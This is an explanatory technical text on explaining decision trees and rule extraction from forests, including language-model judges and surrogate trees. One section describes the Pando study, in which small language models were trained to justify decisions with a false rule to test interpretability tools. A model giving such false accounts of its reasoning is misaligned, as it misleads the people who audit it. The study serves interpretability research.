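Whichever sensor the tree tests first, the alarm sounds if that sensor is on. If it is off, the tree must test another, and so on until it has tested every sensor. One path therefore predicts an alarm when the first $m-1$ sensors are off and the last is on, even though the last sensor being on is sufficient. With 20 sensors, 19 of the 20 conditions on this path are redundant, and every order of tests produces such a path.

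In this extreme example, each "off" condition on the long path has a sibling leaf that also predicts an alarm, so the sibling-leaf certificate removes all 19 at once. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives a harder example, in which the sensors form pairs and the alarm sounds if both sensors in at least one pair are on. For four sensors, several standard programs produce a tree with the path "1 on, 2 off, 3 on, 4 on", although "3 on, 4 on" is sufficient. The sibling-leaf certificate removes "2 off" but not "1 on", because the "1 off" branch leads to further tests. The full check removes both. With more pairs, the path can grow with the number of sensors while the explanation still has two conditions.

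Izza and colleagues also show that a tree has no redundancy exactly when every path rule is a prime implicant, meaning a sufficient set of conditions that stops being sufficient if any condition is removed. The three-way weather tree is an example. Most functions don't allow such a tree, because a tree's paths never overlap and prime implicants often do. If an alarm sounds when either of two sensors is on, its prime implicants are "1 on" and "2 on". Both hold when both sensors are on, so no tree can have just these two as its paths to "alarm". Izza and colleagues therefore consider trees without redundancy extremely unlikely in practice.

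### How common redundant conditions are

The 2020 experiments covered 80 public datasets and two learning programs. One was Interpretable AI (IAI), a commercial tool for optimal trees, which the researchers limited to six levels of tests. The other was Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), which usually grew deeper trees. On average, 32.1 percent of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9 percent of those in the ITI trees contained redundant conditions. The averages hide wide differences, as these datasets show:

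| Dataset | IAI paths | Redundant | ITI paths | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | 22 | 86% | 29 | 65% |
| Bank marketing | 57 | 5% | 734 | 69% |
| Spam email | 32 | 37% | 72 | 76% |
| Letter recognition | 64 | 1% | 2,429 | 6% |

Depth seems to contribute to redundancy in the bank data, where ITI's tree had 19 levels. But depth can't be the whole explanation, since ITI's letter tree had 46 levels and few redundant paths.

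Across the 30 datasets that Izza and colleagues reported, the average share of redundant conditions in a tree's redundant paths ranged from 9 to 65 percent. These paths covered an average of 20.1 percent of the feature space for IAI and 37.7 percent for ITI. The coverage figures count all possible combinations of feature values equally, so they don't show how often an actual customer or email would end up on a redundant path.

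Izza and colleagues extended the search in their 2022 paper and found that, on some larger datasets, redundant features outnumbered necessary ones by more than seven to one. They also examined published trees from programs that search for optimal sparse trees, and found that 55 to 75 percent of the paths contained redundant conditions. In one of these trees, which classifies tic-tac-toe boards, a path requires an x in both right-hand corners and no x in the centre or either left-hand corner. The x's in the right-hand corners are enough to guarantee the prediction.

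Most of the trees collected from textbooks and surveys produced rules with conditions that could be removed without changing any prediction. In one tree, a rule predicts that a user of an online forum reads a post if it is short, belongs to an existing thread and comes from a known author. The thread condition is unnecessary because the tree also predicts that the user reads short posts in new threads.

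### Does redundancy make trees uninterpretable?

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable" if interpretability means succinct explanations. They worry that when software shows a doctor the path as the reason for a diagnosis, a needless condition may distract the doctor from the symptoms that matter. Readers can't easily find the needless conditions themselves, because even in the small weather tree they have to compare the path with every path that leads to the other prediction.

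A computer can make the comparison almost instantly. In the 2020 experiments, IAI took 70 seconds on average to train a tree, and removing the redundant conditions took 0.06 seconds. For ITI, the removal took longer than the training, but still only 0.29 seconds on average. Izza and colleagues, who developed the removal algorithms, recommend them as the remedy. The same task is hard for many other models, so this speed is an argument in favour of trees.

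The reply is convincing against the general claim. The experiments give a good reason not to present a raw path as the explanation for a prediction, but a much weaker reason to deny that trees are interpretable, since about two thirds of the IAI paths had no conditions to remove. The full path is also still useful for finding out what the program did. The shortened rule 6 doesn't mention wind, but the program still tests the wind on every morning that has normal humidity and isn't overcast. The short rule is better for explaining what guaranteed the prediction, but a technician investigating a faulty wind sensor needs the full path.

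### Same prediction, different reliability

So far, a condition has counted as redundant if the predicted class stays the same without it. Hong and colleagues object that such a condition may still separate groups for which the prediction is more reliable from groups for which it is less reliable.

Suppose a lender's tree predicts repayment for everyone without an earlier default, and for people with an earlier default only if their income is high. In the training data, 60 of 100 people with a high income and an earlier default repaid, as did 294 of 300 people with a high income and no earlier default. The sibling-leaf certificate shortens "if earlier default and income high, then repays" to "if income high, then repays". No prediction changes, but the rule's reliability rises from 60 percent to 88.5 percent (354 of 400). A lender who sets interest rates by the shortened rule would charge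 high-income people with an earlier default far too little.

Hong and colleagues therefore propose another method for rules that come with a reliability. It considers only mismatched conditions, and it deletes them only if the reliability of the rule stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of its original value:

$$\big|\,\text{reliability after} - \text{reliability before}\,\big| \le \varepsilon .$$

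The limit applies to rises in the rule's score as well as falls. Quinlan's procedure deletes a condition whenever the score is at least as high without it, so it would drop "earlier default". The new method keeps the condition because it treats the rise of 28.5 percentage points as a sign that the shortened rule describes a different group.

The program also protects mismatched conditions inside any part of the tree where all leaves predict the same class. The splits there can't affect the prediction, so they probably serve to separate cases by reliability. The program first tries deleting all the remaining candidates in a rule together. If this changes the reliability too much, it tries them one by one, starting near the leaf, and keeps each deletion that leaves the total change within the limit.

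For rules that only state a class, a variant deletes all of a rule's mismatched conditions at once if the shortened rule is correct on a list of known cases. In the weather tree, seven conditions are mismatched, and deleting them gives the same rules as the full path check. The list contains only the 14 recorded mornings, so the variant alone offers no guarantee for the other 22, but here the path check provides one.

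Removing conditions with the reliability-based method can change predictions. The sibling-leaf certificate guarantees that predictions stay the same but does not take reliability into account, so a user who needs both has to check the reliability of its results separately.

### Four methods on eight datasets

Hong and colleagues compared their two methods with Quinlan's 1987 test and the path check of Izza and colleagues. They used eight datasets, including income, credit and medical data, and divided each into training and test cases in 30 different ways. For every division they grew one tree with CART and one with IAI, each at most six levels deep, and gave all four methods the same trees. The results for CART were:

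| Method | Conditions deleted | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Test cases with conflicting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling-leaf certificate | 8.6% | 0 | 0% |
| Path check | 10.8% | 0 | 0% |
| Reliability-based method | 27.3% | +0.63 | 2.3% |
| Quinlan's test | 63.6% | +1.04 | 55.4% |

The zeros follow from the proofs. The first two rows show how few conditions an exact method can remove. In CART trees, the certificate removed about four fifths as many as the full check, but in IAI trees it removed slightly more, 8.35 percent against 8.30. The full check should find everything that the certificate finds, but it probably missed some conditions because Izza and colleagues' method removes all of a feature's conditions together. If a path tests age twice, their check must drop both conditions or neither, whereas the certificate can drop one.

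Quinlan's test deleted far more conditions and slightly improved accuracy on average. But a small change in accuracy can hide large changes in who gets which prediction. On German credit data with IAI trees, the test raised accuracy by one percentage point but changed the share of one class that the model recognised by 31 points on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Quinlan because his full procedure then removes whole rules, which could have resolved some of the conflicts.

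For the reliability-based method, Hong and colleagues chose the tolerance separately for each dataset from six values between 0 and 0.20. They picked the value that deleted the most conditions while average accuracy did not fall and average conflict stayed below 5 percent. This selection partly explains why conflict was low and accuracy did not fall. A user who fixed the tolerance in advance might see worse results or fewer deletions.

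The methods differ most in speed. In a separate test, Hong and colleagues timed them on trees with 128 leaves and 2,048 training cases, and on trees with 32 leaves and about a million cases:

| Method | 128 leaves, 2,048 cases | 32 leaves, 1,048,576 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling-leaf certificate | 0.007 s | 0.002 s |
| Path check | 0.17 s | 0.008 s |
| Reliability-based method | 0.019 s | 0.27 s |
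| Quinlan's test | 18.2 s | 64.7 s |

The certificate and the path check don't use the training data, so their running time depends only on the tree. The path check compares each path with the paths that lead to a different prediction, and its running time can grow with the square of the number of leaves. The other two methods count cases for each deletion they consider. Quinlan's test is by far the slowest because it recalculates its tables for all the remaining conditions after every deletion.

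## Rules from forests and from trees that imitate other models

A forest combines the predictions of many trees, so it has no single set of paths that a program could check for redundant conditions. In a random forest, the most common kind, each tree grows from a different random sample of the training cases and considers only a random selection of features at each node. The trees' predictions are then averaged or put to a vote. Forests usually predict better than single trees and change less when the data changes slightly, but a reader can't follow one path from the first question to the prediction.

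### A vote instead of a path

Suppose a forest consists of three trees with one test each. Every leaf predicts the more common class among its training cases, and a tie counts as "don't play":

| Tree | Answer yes (play / don't) | Answer no (play / don't) |
|---|---|---|
| overcast? | play (4 / 0) | don't play (5 / 5) |
| humidity normal? | play (6 / 1) | don't play (3 / 4) |
| calm? | play (6 / 2) | don't play (3 / 3) |

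The forest predicts "play" if at least two of the trees do. That happens when a morning is overcast with normal humidity, overcast and calm, or calm with normal humidity. None of these three rules appears in any tree, because each tree's rules have only one condition. The vote is right on 11 of the 14 mornings. It misses cases 4, 11 and 12, which suited play but got only one vote each.

*Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning* (Zhang, Hóu and colleagues, 2021) points out that every case satisfies exactly one rule from each tree. For case 5, a rainy and calm morning with normal humidity, these rules are "not overcast: don't play", "humidity normal: play" and "calm: play". The first contradicts the forest's prediction. The other two explain it only if the reader knows how the forest combines the rules.

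Zhang and colleagues add up the training cases in the leaves a case reaches instead of giving each tree one vote. Case 1, a sunny, humid and calm morning, then gets "play" by 14 cases to 11, although two of the three trees vote against playing. This method predicts "play" unless the morning is humid, windy and not overcast. It is also right on 11 of the 14 mornings, but it agrees with the majority vote on only 8.

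Real forests are far larger. Zhang and colleagues mention a model for a dataset of a million flights that has 100 trees with more than 32,000 branches each, so every prediction depends on 100 rules out of more than three million. Writing out the combined rules doesn't make the forest easier to read. If 21 one-test trees each test a different feature, the forest predicts "play" when at least 11 of them vote for it, and there are 352,716 ways to choose those 11. Any readable summary of a large forest therefore has to leave something out.

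### Fidelity and accuracy

A short summary of the three-tree forest is "play if humidity is normal, otherwise don't". This rule agrees with the forest in 11 of the 14 cases, a fidelity of 11/14, and predicts the actual outcome in 10, an accuracy of 10/14.

Accuracy and fidelity count different cases. On case 11 the summary is right and the forest is wrong, which raises the summary's accuracy and lowers its fidelity. On cases 4 and 12 both are wrong in the same way, which lowers accuracy and raises fidelity. Bonasera and Carrizosa say that someone who wants to understand an existing model needs fidelity, whereas someone who wants a readable replacement needs accuracy on new cases. They note that earlier work on extracting rules from forests compared methods by accuracy and neglected fidelity.

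The scores are still connected. If the forest has accuracy $a$ and the summary has accuracy $b$ on the same cases, fidelity $F$ must lie within these limits:

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |a - b| .$$

The lower limit holds because two models that are both right about a case must agree on it. A forest with 97 percent accuracy and a summary with 96 percent therefore agree on at least 93 percent of cases, even if they use entirely different features. On an easy task, high fidelity is weak evidence that the summary captures how the forest works.

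Fidelity also depends on which cases are used to measure it. The summary agrees with the forest on 79 percent of the recorded mornings and on 27 of the 36 possible mornings, or 75 percent.

These figures don't measure whether the summary uses the same tests as the forest. Bonasera and Carrizosa call agreement between predictions external fidelity. They use internal fidelity for how the models reach their predictions. One of their measures of internal fidelity is the share of the forest's trees that contribute at least one complete path to the summary. Here that share is one in three, because the summary contains nothing from the outlook and wind trees.

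### How inTrees builds a rule list

Deng's inTrees framework starts by collecting the path rules from every tree. Each tree in a random forest is trained on only part of the data, so the class predicted at a leaf may be wrong for the rule as a whole. Deng therefore suggests keeping only each rule's conditions and taking the prediction from all the training cases that meet them.

The program next measures each rule's coverage, error and length, and tries to shorten it. Starting with the last condition, it compares the rule's error $E_0$ with the error $E_{-i}$ after the removal of condition $i$:

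$$\text{decay}_i = \frac{E_{-i} - E_0}{\max(E_0, s)} .$$

Here $s$ is a tiny number, $10^{-6}$ in Deng's software, that prevents division by zero. If the decay is below a threshold such as 0.05, the method removes the condition. A single deletion can therefore raise a rule's error from 10 percent to just under 10.5 percent.

Because the scale is relative, even a small increase in error produces a large decay if the rule had made no errors. For example, path rule 5 of the weather tree is "if not overcast, humidity normal and calm, then play". Without "calm", its error rises from 0 to 0.2, a decay of 200,000. The program keeps "calm" and "humidity normal" and deletes only "not overcast", whereas Quinlan's significance test deleted all three conditions.

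A large forest still leaves far too many rules, and many of them are near copies. Deng turns each rule into a new feature that is 1 for cases that meet its conditions and 0 for the rest. He then runs a feature-selection program on these columns. It multiplies the information gain of any rule it hasn't yet used by a penalty factor,

$$\lambda_i = \lambda_0\left(1 - \gamma\,\frac{l_i}{l^*}\right),$$

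where $l_i$ is the rule's length and $l^*$ is the length of the longest rule. With $\lambda_0 = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a four-condition rule keeps half of its gain if four is the maximum, and a two-condition rule keeps three quarters. A new rule has to add enough information to overcome this penalty, and long rules have to add more.

Finally, the program arranges the rules in a decision list by separate and conquer, always taking the rule with the lowest error on the remaining cases. It breaks ties by higher coverage, then by shorter length. The program stops when the default rule does at least as well as the others.

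Applied to the six rules of the three-tree forest, this last step begins with "overcast: play", which has no errors. On the other ten mornings the two humidity rules tie, with one error in five each. If the program takes "humidity normal: play", the finished list is:

```
if overcast:               play
else if humidity normal:   play
else if windy:             don't play
else:                      don't play
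```

The third line changes nothing, but the program added it because it is right on both mornings it still covers. The list is right on 12 of the 14 mornings, one more than the forest, but its fidelity to the forest is only 11/14. This is because inTrees takes its rules from the forest but selects them by the observed outcomes, without checking whether the list agrees with the forest.

### Rules with weights

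A forest is a set of weighted rules in which every tree has the same weight. RuleFit, SIRUS and node harvest are methods for finding a much smaller set with better weights. All three take rules from inner nodes as well as leaves, so the first conditions on a long path also form shorter candidate rules. The methods normally grow their own trees, but the six rules above are enough to show how they differ.

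RuleFit adds up the weights of all the rules a case satisfies. It can also include the original features, so a steady effect of age doesn't need a staircase of rules. In its simplest form, it chooses the weights $w_j$ by minimising

$$\tfrac12 \sum_i \Big(y_i - b - \sum_j w_j r_j(x_i)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j| ,$$

where $r_j(x_i)$ is 1 if case $i$ meets rule $j$'s conditions and 0 otherwise, $y_i$ is the outcome and $b$ is a constant. The second term, known as the LASSO penalty, sets many weights to exactly zero.

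With "play" as 1, "don't play" as 0 and $\lambda = 1$, RuleFit gives "overcast" a weight of 0.150 and "humidity normal" a weight of 0.143, and drops "calm". The constant is 0.529, so every morning scores above one half and the model always predicts "play". Without the penalty, the same two rules would get weights of 0.500 and 0.429, and humid mornings without overcast would score only 0.286. The penalty picks out two useful rules but shrinks their weights so much that the predictions become useless. In practice, a user would try several values of $\lambda$.

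In *SR4-Fit*, Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026) use one set of weights to select rules and another to make predictions, with a further penalty that keeps the two sets close together. They report that their program was more accurate, stable and compact than RuleFit and single decision trees across 14 benchmark datasets.

SIRUS selects rules by how often they recur across trees. Two trees might use "age below 45.7" and "age below 45.9", which a program would count as different conditions, so SIRUS allows only a few thresholds per feature, taken from the quantiles of the training data. It then keeps the paths that occur in more than a chosen share of the trees and removes those that more frequent rules already imply, such as "not overcast" when "overcast" is already a rule.

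Each rule in SIRUS also has an "else" value, the average outcome of the cases that don't meet its conditions. "Humidity normal" contributes 6/7 when it applies and 3/7 when it doesn't. For classification SIRUS averages these contributions, and for numerical outcomes it fits non-negative weights. If all three tests pass the frequency threshold, the average is above one half unless the morning is humid, windy and not overcast. Recurrence makes the rules more stable than those of a single tree, but they can still be false because the trees all come from the same table and share its chance patterns.

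Node harvest predicts a weighted average of the mean outcomes at the nodes a case satisfies. Its weights can't be negative, and for every training case the weights of the nodes that cover it must add up to 1. Subject to these limits, the program minimises the squared error. For the six weather rules, the limits force both answers to a test to have the same weight. The best solution gives 10/19 to the outlook rules, 9/19 to the humidity rules and nothing to wind. An overcast, humid morning then scores

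$$\tfrac{10}{19}\times 1 + \tfrac{9}{19}\times\tfrac37 = 0.73 .$$

Only humid mornings without overcast score below 0.5, at 0.47. Node harvest therefore makes the same predictions as the inTrees list, but a reader has to do a small calculation instead of stopping at the first line that applies.

### Choosing rules by optimisation

RuleFit handles near-duplicate rules poorly, and these are common in forests of shallow trees. If two rules cover exactly the same cases, the LASSO penalty is the same whether one rule has all the weight or they split it. *FIRE*, by Liu and Mazumder, uses a penalty that grows more slowly as a weight gets larger and eventually stops growing, so it favours a single large weight and shrinks it less. A second penalty on differences between the weights of neighbouring leaves favours rules from the same part of a tree, which share conditions. In one example, 16 selected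 rules came from 6 trees instead of 16, with 44 percent fewer inner nodes to read. Liu and Mazumder report test errors up to 46 percent lower than RuleFit's for small rule sets.

Bonasera and Carrizosa avoid weights altogether. Their program uses integer programming, a method for optimising yes/no choices, to select rules so that every training case satisfies exactly one of them:

$$\max_z\; \lambda \sum_j \phi_j z_j - (1-\lambda)\sum_j \xi_j z_j \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j A_{ij} z_j = 1 \text{ for every case } i .$$

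The variable $z_j$ is 1 if the program selects rule $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if case $i$ satisfies that rule. The loss $\xi_j$ counts the rule's errors, and the stability $\phi_j$ measures how much its tests overlap with those of the other rules in the forest. The problem also limits the number of rules. Among the six weather rules, only pairs formed from the two answers to the same test satisfy the constraint. All three pairs have the same stability, but the humidity pair makes four errors while the outlook and wind pairs make five each. The program therefore selects "play if humidity is normal, otherwise don't".

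The constraint covers only the training cases, so a new case may satisfy several selected rules, which can conflict, or none. Bonasera and Carrizosa use the rule with the highest coverage when several apply, and the majority class when none does.

The same six rules thus lead to four different models besides the forest itself:

| Method | Predicts "play" if | Accuracy | Fidelity to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
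| Majority vote | at least two of: overcast, humidity normal, calm | 11/14 | 14/14 |
| inTrees | overcast or humidity normal | 12/14 | 11/14 |
| Node harvest | overcast or humidity normal | 12/14 | 11/14 |
| SIRUS | overcast, humidity normal or calm | 11/14 | 8/14 |
| Integer programming | humidity normal | 10/14 | 11/14 |
| RuleFit with $\lambda = 1$ | always | 9/14 | 6/14 |

The table shows that a rule taken from a forest can end up in a model that behaves quite differently from the forest, but 14 mornings are too few to rank the methods.

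Many methods also attach a probability to each rule. The observed share of correct cases overstates the accuracy of rules that cover few cases, so *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) combines two more cautious estimates. The first multiplies smoothed evidence from the separate conditions, and the second pulls the observed share towards the forest's class shares for that region. The first estimate gets a weight of $N/(N+50)$ for a rule that covers $N$ training cases.

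For "overcast: play", this lowers the probability only from 100 to 98.8 percent, because the forest's own leaf is also pure. The typical effect on real data was much larger. Across 23 datasets, RCProb reduced log-loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, by a median of 71.9 percent for random forests compared with the method it extends. It also produced 38.7 percent fewer rules, with no detectable difference in classification performance.

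### Trees fitted to another model's predictions

Building a surrogate tree doesn't require access to the inside of the model it imitates. A program runs the model on each case, replaces the real outcomes with the model's predictions and grows an ordinary tree from the new table. The model can be a forest, a neural network or anything else that returns predictions.

For the three-tree forest, the last column of the weather table would contain "play" for cases 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 and 13. "Humidity high?" has the largest Gini gain at the root, 0.163, so a surrogate with a single test gives the familiar summary. A surrogate that keeps splitting reaches 14/14 fidelity with five tests, but its accuracy remains 11/14 because it copies the forest's three mistakes.

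Surrogate trees with different tests can agree with the forest on every case in the table. Only cases 3 and 12 reach the lowest node on the humid side. Case 3 is hot and calm, and case 12 is mild and windy, so "hot?" separates them as well as "windy?" does. If the program breaks the tie by choosing "hot?", the surrogate tests temperature, which none of the forest's trees do, and disagrees with the forest on three of the 36 possible mornings. The remedy, as in *Approximation Trees*, is to generate more cases. Here the forest can label all 36 mornings, which removes the tie.

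Choosing suitable cases is harder when the model controls something, as in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Suppose a neural network has learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. It keeps the pole nearly upright, so a record of its actions contains few examples of a badly tilted pole. A surrogate tree trained on this record may copy 99 percent of the actions and still fail, because one small error can tilt the pole further than in any example the tree was trained on.

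VIPER, a method from 2018, puts the tree in control and records the network's action for each situation that arises. It adds these answers to the training cases, grows a new tree and repeats the process. It also gives more weight to situations where the wrong action can lose more points. If the best action is worth 10 points and the worst 9, the weight is 1. If the worst is worth −100, the weight is 110. For a controller, the share of matching actions is therefore a poor measure of fidelity unless it accounts for where the mismatches occur and how many points they lose.

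### Twelve methods compared

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 ways of summarising a random forest, using 11 simulations and 67 public datasets. Six of the methods fit a linear model or some kind of tree to the forest's predictions, and two produce a representative tree. The other four are inTrees, RuleFit, SIRUS and node harvest. The researchers fitted RuleFit, SIRUS and node harvest to the forest's predictions instead of the real outcomes. They repeated each simulation 100 times, divided each dataset into ten parts for testing and limited most summaries to a similar size.

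Their measures included agreement with the forest's predictions, similarity in the variables used, the number of tests or other components, and performance on the real outcomes. On the public datasets, these methods had the best average results:

| Goal | Numerical outcomes (28 datasets) | Classes (39 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM | inTrees |
| Use the same variables as the forest | most representative tree | most representative tree |
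| Keep the summary small | artificial representative tree | artificial representative tree |
| Predict the real outcomes | SLIM | inTrees |

SLIM, which grows a tree with a separate linear model in each leaf, came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 datasets with numerical outcomes. The most representative tree is the one in the forest with the smallest average distance to the others. The artificial representative tree is a new tree, built by choosing the splits that bring it closest to the forest. In the simulations it needed only two to five tests.

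Close agreement with the forest's predictions often didn't go with similar use of variables. In one simulation, where the class depended on an exclusive-or rule (true when exactly one of two conditions holds), RuleFit came closest to the forest's predictions but used considerably different variables. In two of the simulations with numerical outcomes, the most representative tree was the most similar to the forest in its use of variables but agreed least with its predictions. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that agreement in predictions alone doesn't justify treating a summary's tests as the forest's.

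Two models can agree closely because both have learned the same task. In one simulation of digit recognition with irrelevant variables added, an ordinary decision tree trained without the forest's predictions matched the forest best. inTrees, which had the highest agreement on the public classification datasets, also selects its rules by the real outcomes.

In a simulation with 100 variables, of which 8 affected the outcome, node harvest typically found 7 of the 8 and used none of the others. The most representative tree used all 100, and Mairhöfer and colleagues count its reliance on noise against it. Node harvest gave the better answer here about which variables affect the outcome. But the representative tree was part of the forest, and in an audit of the forest, leaving out irrelevant variables that it uses would hide a fault.

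The rankings have important gaps. The available software for six of the methods, including SLIM, SIRUS and node harvest, didn't support the classification tests, so inTrees ranked first among fewer methods. Node harvest gave results for only 13 of the 28 datasets with numerical outcomes. SLIM looks compact partly because the count of tests excludes the coefficients in its leaves. The researchers also did little tuning, and different settings could change the rankings.

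### Language models trained to follow a known tree

A researcher can look up which variables a forest's trees test. A neural network has no such list, so it's difficult to check whether an explanation names the right variables. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, avoid this problem by training a language model to behave like a known decision tree.

Each tree makes a yes/no decision from ten named fields, such as the colour and horsepower of a car. The three scenarios are buying a car, selecting a film and violating a safety policy. Every path in a tree tests the same one to four fields, though possibly in a different order. For each tree, the researchers trained a small language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, on 100,000 examples. They kept the 720 models that matched their tree on more than 95 percent of validation cases.

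A third of the models learned only the decisions. Another third also learned to name the fields that mattered, and the rest learned to justify their decisions with a false rule based on entirely different fields. This design lets researchers distinguish what a tool finds inside a model from what anyone could learn by asking it.

An evaluating program saw ten random cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool. One language model wrote down a rule from this evidence, and another applied it to 90 further cases. Average accuracy in predicting the model's decisions was:

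| Evidence besides the ten cases | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The only internal tools that consistently helped were gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each part of the input would affect the decision, and relevance patching, a related method. The others, including circuit tracing, which tries to reconstruct the steps of the computation, improved accuracy by half a point at most and sometimes lowered it. When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked better than any tool.

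The successful tools were better at finding the fields than at recovering the full rule. Zhong and colleagues score the fields named in a proposed rule with F1, which is 100 percent if the rule names all the right fields and no others. For models without trained explanations, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4 percent. With four fields, it raised the score from 34.0 to 56.7 percent, but accuracy only from 57.2 to 60.8 percent. A tool that finds the right fields must still find the thresholds and the combinations of answers.

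Another program used no information from inside the model but assumed that the rule was a decision tree. It sampled trees that fitted the ten cases and took their majority vote. It reached 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 percent in the three settings, close to the best internal tool. Part of the difficulty is therefore that many trees fit the same ten cases. But an auditor of an ordinary language model couldn't assume that its rule is a small tree over ten named fields.

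Zhong and colleagues also investigated why most tools failed by measuring how much of the variation in a tool's scores depended on whether a field belonged to the planted rule. The share was 56 percent for relevance patching, 19 percent for gradients, and at most about 2 percent for the other tools they analysed. For several of those other tools, the scores depended mainly on which field was being scored, whether or not it affected the decision.

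A planted tree can test a field that has no effect on its answers, so it isn't a perfect answer key. Zhong and colleagues say that testing the chosen fields on every path ensures that the rule depends on all of them, but it doesn't. Suppose a tree tests colour and then horsepower, and labels both leaves for red cars "yes" and both leaves for other cars "no". The answers are evenly balanced, but horsepower never affects them. Unless the researchers exclude such trees, a tool loses points for leaving out a redundant field.

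They don't claim that a trained language model stores its policy as a decision tree, since training required only that its decisions match the tree's. Like a high-fidelity surrogate, the planted tree predicts what the model will decide, but the order of its tests needn't match any sequence of steps in the model.

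## Conditions written as questions for a language model

A language model can answer the tests in a real decision tree instead of imitating a whole tree. Each node holds a question in ordinary language, so the tree can classify texts that nobody has turned into a table of features.

Morris, Singh and colleagues developed this design in *Tree Prompting* (2023) to get better results from small language models without retraining them. Each node holds a prompt, the text sent to the model. A fixed mapping turns the model's output into one of two answers, for example by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". CART then treats the answers as yes/no features and picks the prompts that best separate the classes. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the trees averaged 84.8 percent accuracy on 13 text datasets and needed 6.6 model calls per case. A single prompt with examples averaged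 73.1 percent.

Many of these trees are hard to read. In the main version, each prompt is a random selection of labeled training examples, so a "yes" from the model has no obvious meaning. Morris and colleagues concede that a tree is only as interpretable as its prompts, and they also tried plain instructions as prompts. One tree built with instructions, which classifies the emotions in tweets, first tests whether the emotion is love and further down whether it is anger.

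In *ACT*, Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rewrite the question at each node. The model compares the cases that the current question sorts correctly with those it gets wrong, then proposes a better wording. After 5 to 20 rounds, the program keeps the question with the lowest Gini impurity. On spam, the best trees averaged 99.0 percent across four language models. On descriptions of possible tuberculosis they averaged 72.8 percent, below the 78.8 percent that an ordinary CART tree reached by testing word frequencies. The paper measures interpretability by the length of questions and paths, which doesn't show whether the model interprets a question as a reader would.

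### SemTree's questions and judges

*SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) applies the idea to written rules, such as advertising policies and eligibility conditions. Each question comes with criteria that define when the answer is Yes, No or Unknown. A separate model, the judge, reads the case and gives each answer a probability. The program uses information gain to build the tree from the judge's answers on a set of training cases. When the tree classifies a new case, the program records every question on the path, with the answer, its probabilities and the branch taken, so the record has all the parts of an explicit choice point.

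In most of the experiments the judge is Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe. Jev is a typed decision model, which receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns only a probability for each option. Open models of this type compute a score $z_i$ for each option and convert the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The answer therefore always comes from the list, though it can still be wrong. Tang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Typed Decision Models* that TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's architecture or training data.

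The main test uses ShARC, a dataset in which each case consists of an official rule, a user's question about it, the user's situation and any earlier dialogue. The correct decision is Yes, No, Irrelevant or More, which means that the system needs to ask something else. The results on all 8,276 test cases were:

| Method, with Jev as the judge | Accuracy | Judge calls per case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request for the decision | 68.23% | 1 |
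| Tree built for a different judge | 47.87% | not reported |
| New tree, built from Jev's answers to 12 questions | 64.39% | 2.99 |
| The same after a round of eight more questions | 67.70% | 2.99 |

The final tree gets about 44 fewer cases right than the direct request and needs three times as many calls, but it leaves a record that a person can check. A language model wrote the eight extra questions after seeing some of the tree's errors. Adding these questions corrected 975 test decisions and made 701 others wrong.

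### The same wording, a different condition

The drop to 47.87 percent shows how much a condition depends on the judge. For one question, the earlier judge answered Yes on 199 of 5,243 training cases and No on the rest. Jev answered Yes on 2,156, No on 1,843 and Unknown on 1,244. The two trees also drew on question pools of different sizes, 20 and 12, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap between 47.87 and 64.39 percent.

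Fitting the tree to the judge can also produce a rule that states the opposite of what the tree does. Suppose the 14 weather mornings come as written reports, and the tree that splits outlook three ways tests the wind with the question "is it not windy?". A judge that overlooks the word "not" answers yes on windy mornings. Information gain depends only on how the answers divide the cases, so the program builds the rule "if rain and not windy, then don't play". The tree is right on all 14 mornings with this judge, but it gets all five rainy mornings wrong with a judge that reads the question correctly.

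Such a judge is realistic, since *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) found that every typed decision model it tested, which didn't include Jev, was insensitive to negation in yes/no questions. SemTree's tree for ShARC contains a negated question, which is whether the user's situation states that a condition is *not* satisfied. A tree's accuracy therefore can't show that its questions mean what they appear to mean. Showing that requires checking the individual answers.

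### Unknown as an answer

SemTree sends cases with missing information down a third branch. One ShARC rule says that people who are new to tax credits need to order a claim form. A user asks whether they need the form, but the description of their situation states only where they live. Jev's answers were:

| Question | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the situation confirm a required condition? | Unknown | 0.94 |
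| Is the user's question about the rule's topic? | Yes | 0.90 |
| Does the situation state that the condition is not satisfied? | Unknown | 0.79 |

The decision is More, which is sensible, since nobody knows yet whether this person is new to tax credits. But the last answer didn't affect the decision, because after a Yes to the question about the topic, all three answers to the final question lead to More. Gao and colleagues noticed this node and a similar one. Together they add a judge call on 1,786 of the test cases and never change a decision, so a reviewer can safely replace both with leaves. Until that happens, the record lists a redundant condition among the apparent reasons.

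Unknown can also mean that the rule is irrelevant to the user's situation. All 502 test cases whose correct decision is Irrelevant get Unknown at the root, apparently because a rule on another topic has no condition that the user's situation could confirm. The tree therefore tests for relevance only on the Unknown branch. It correctly labels 450 of the 502 cases Irrelevant and wrongly gives that label to 42 other cases.

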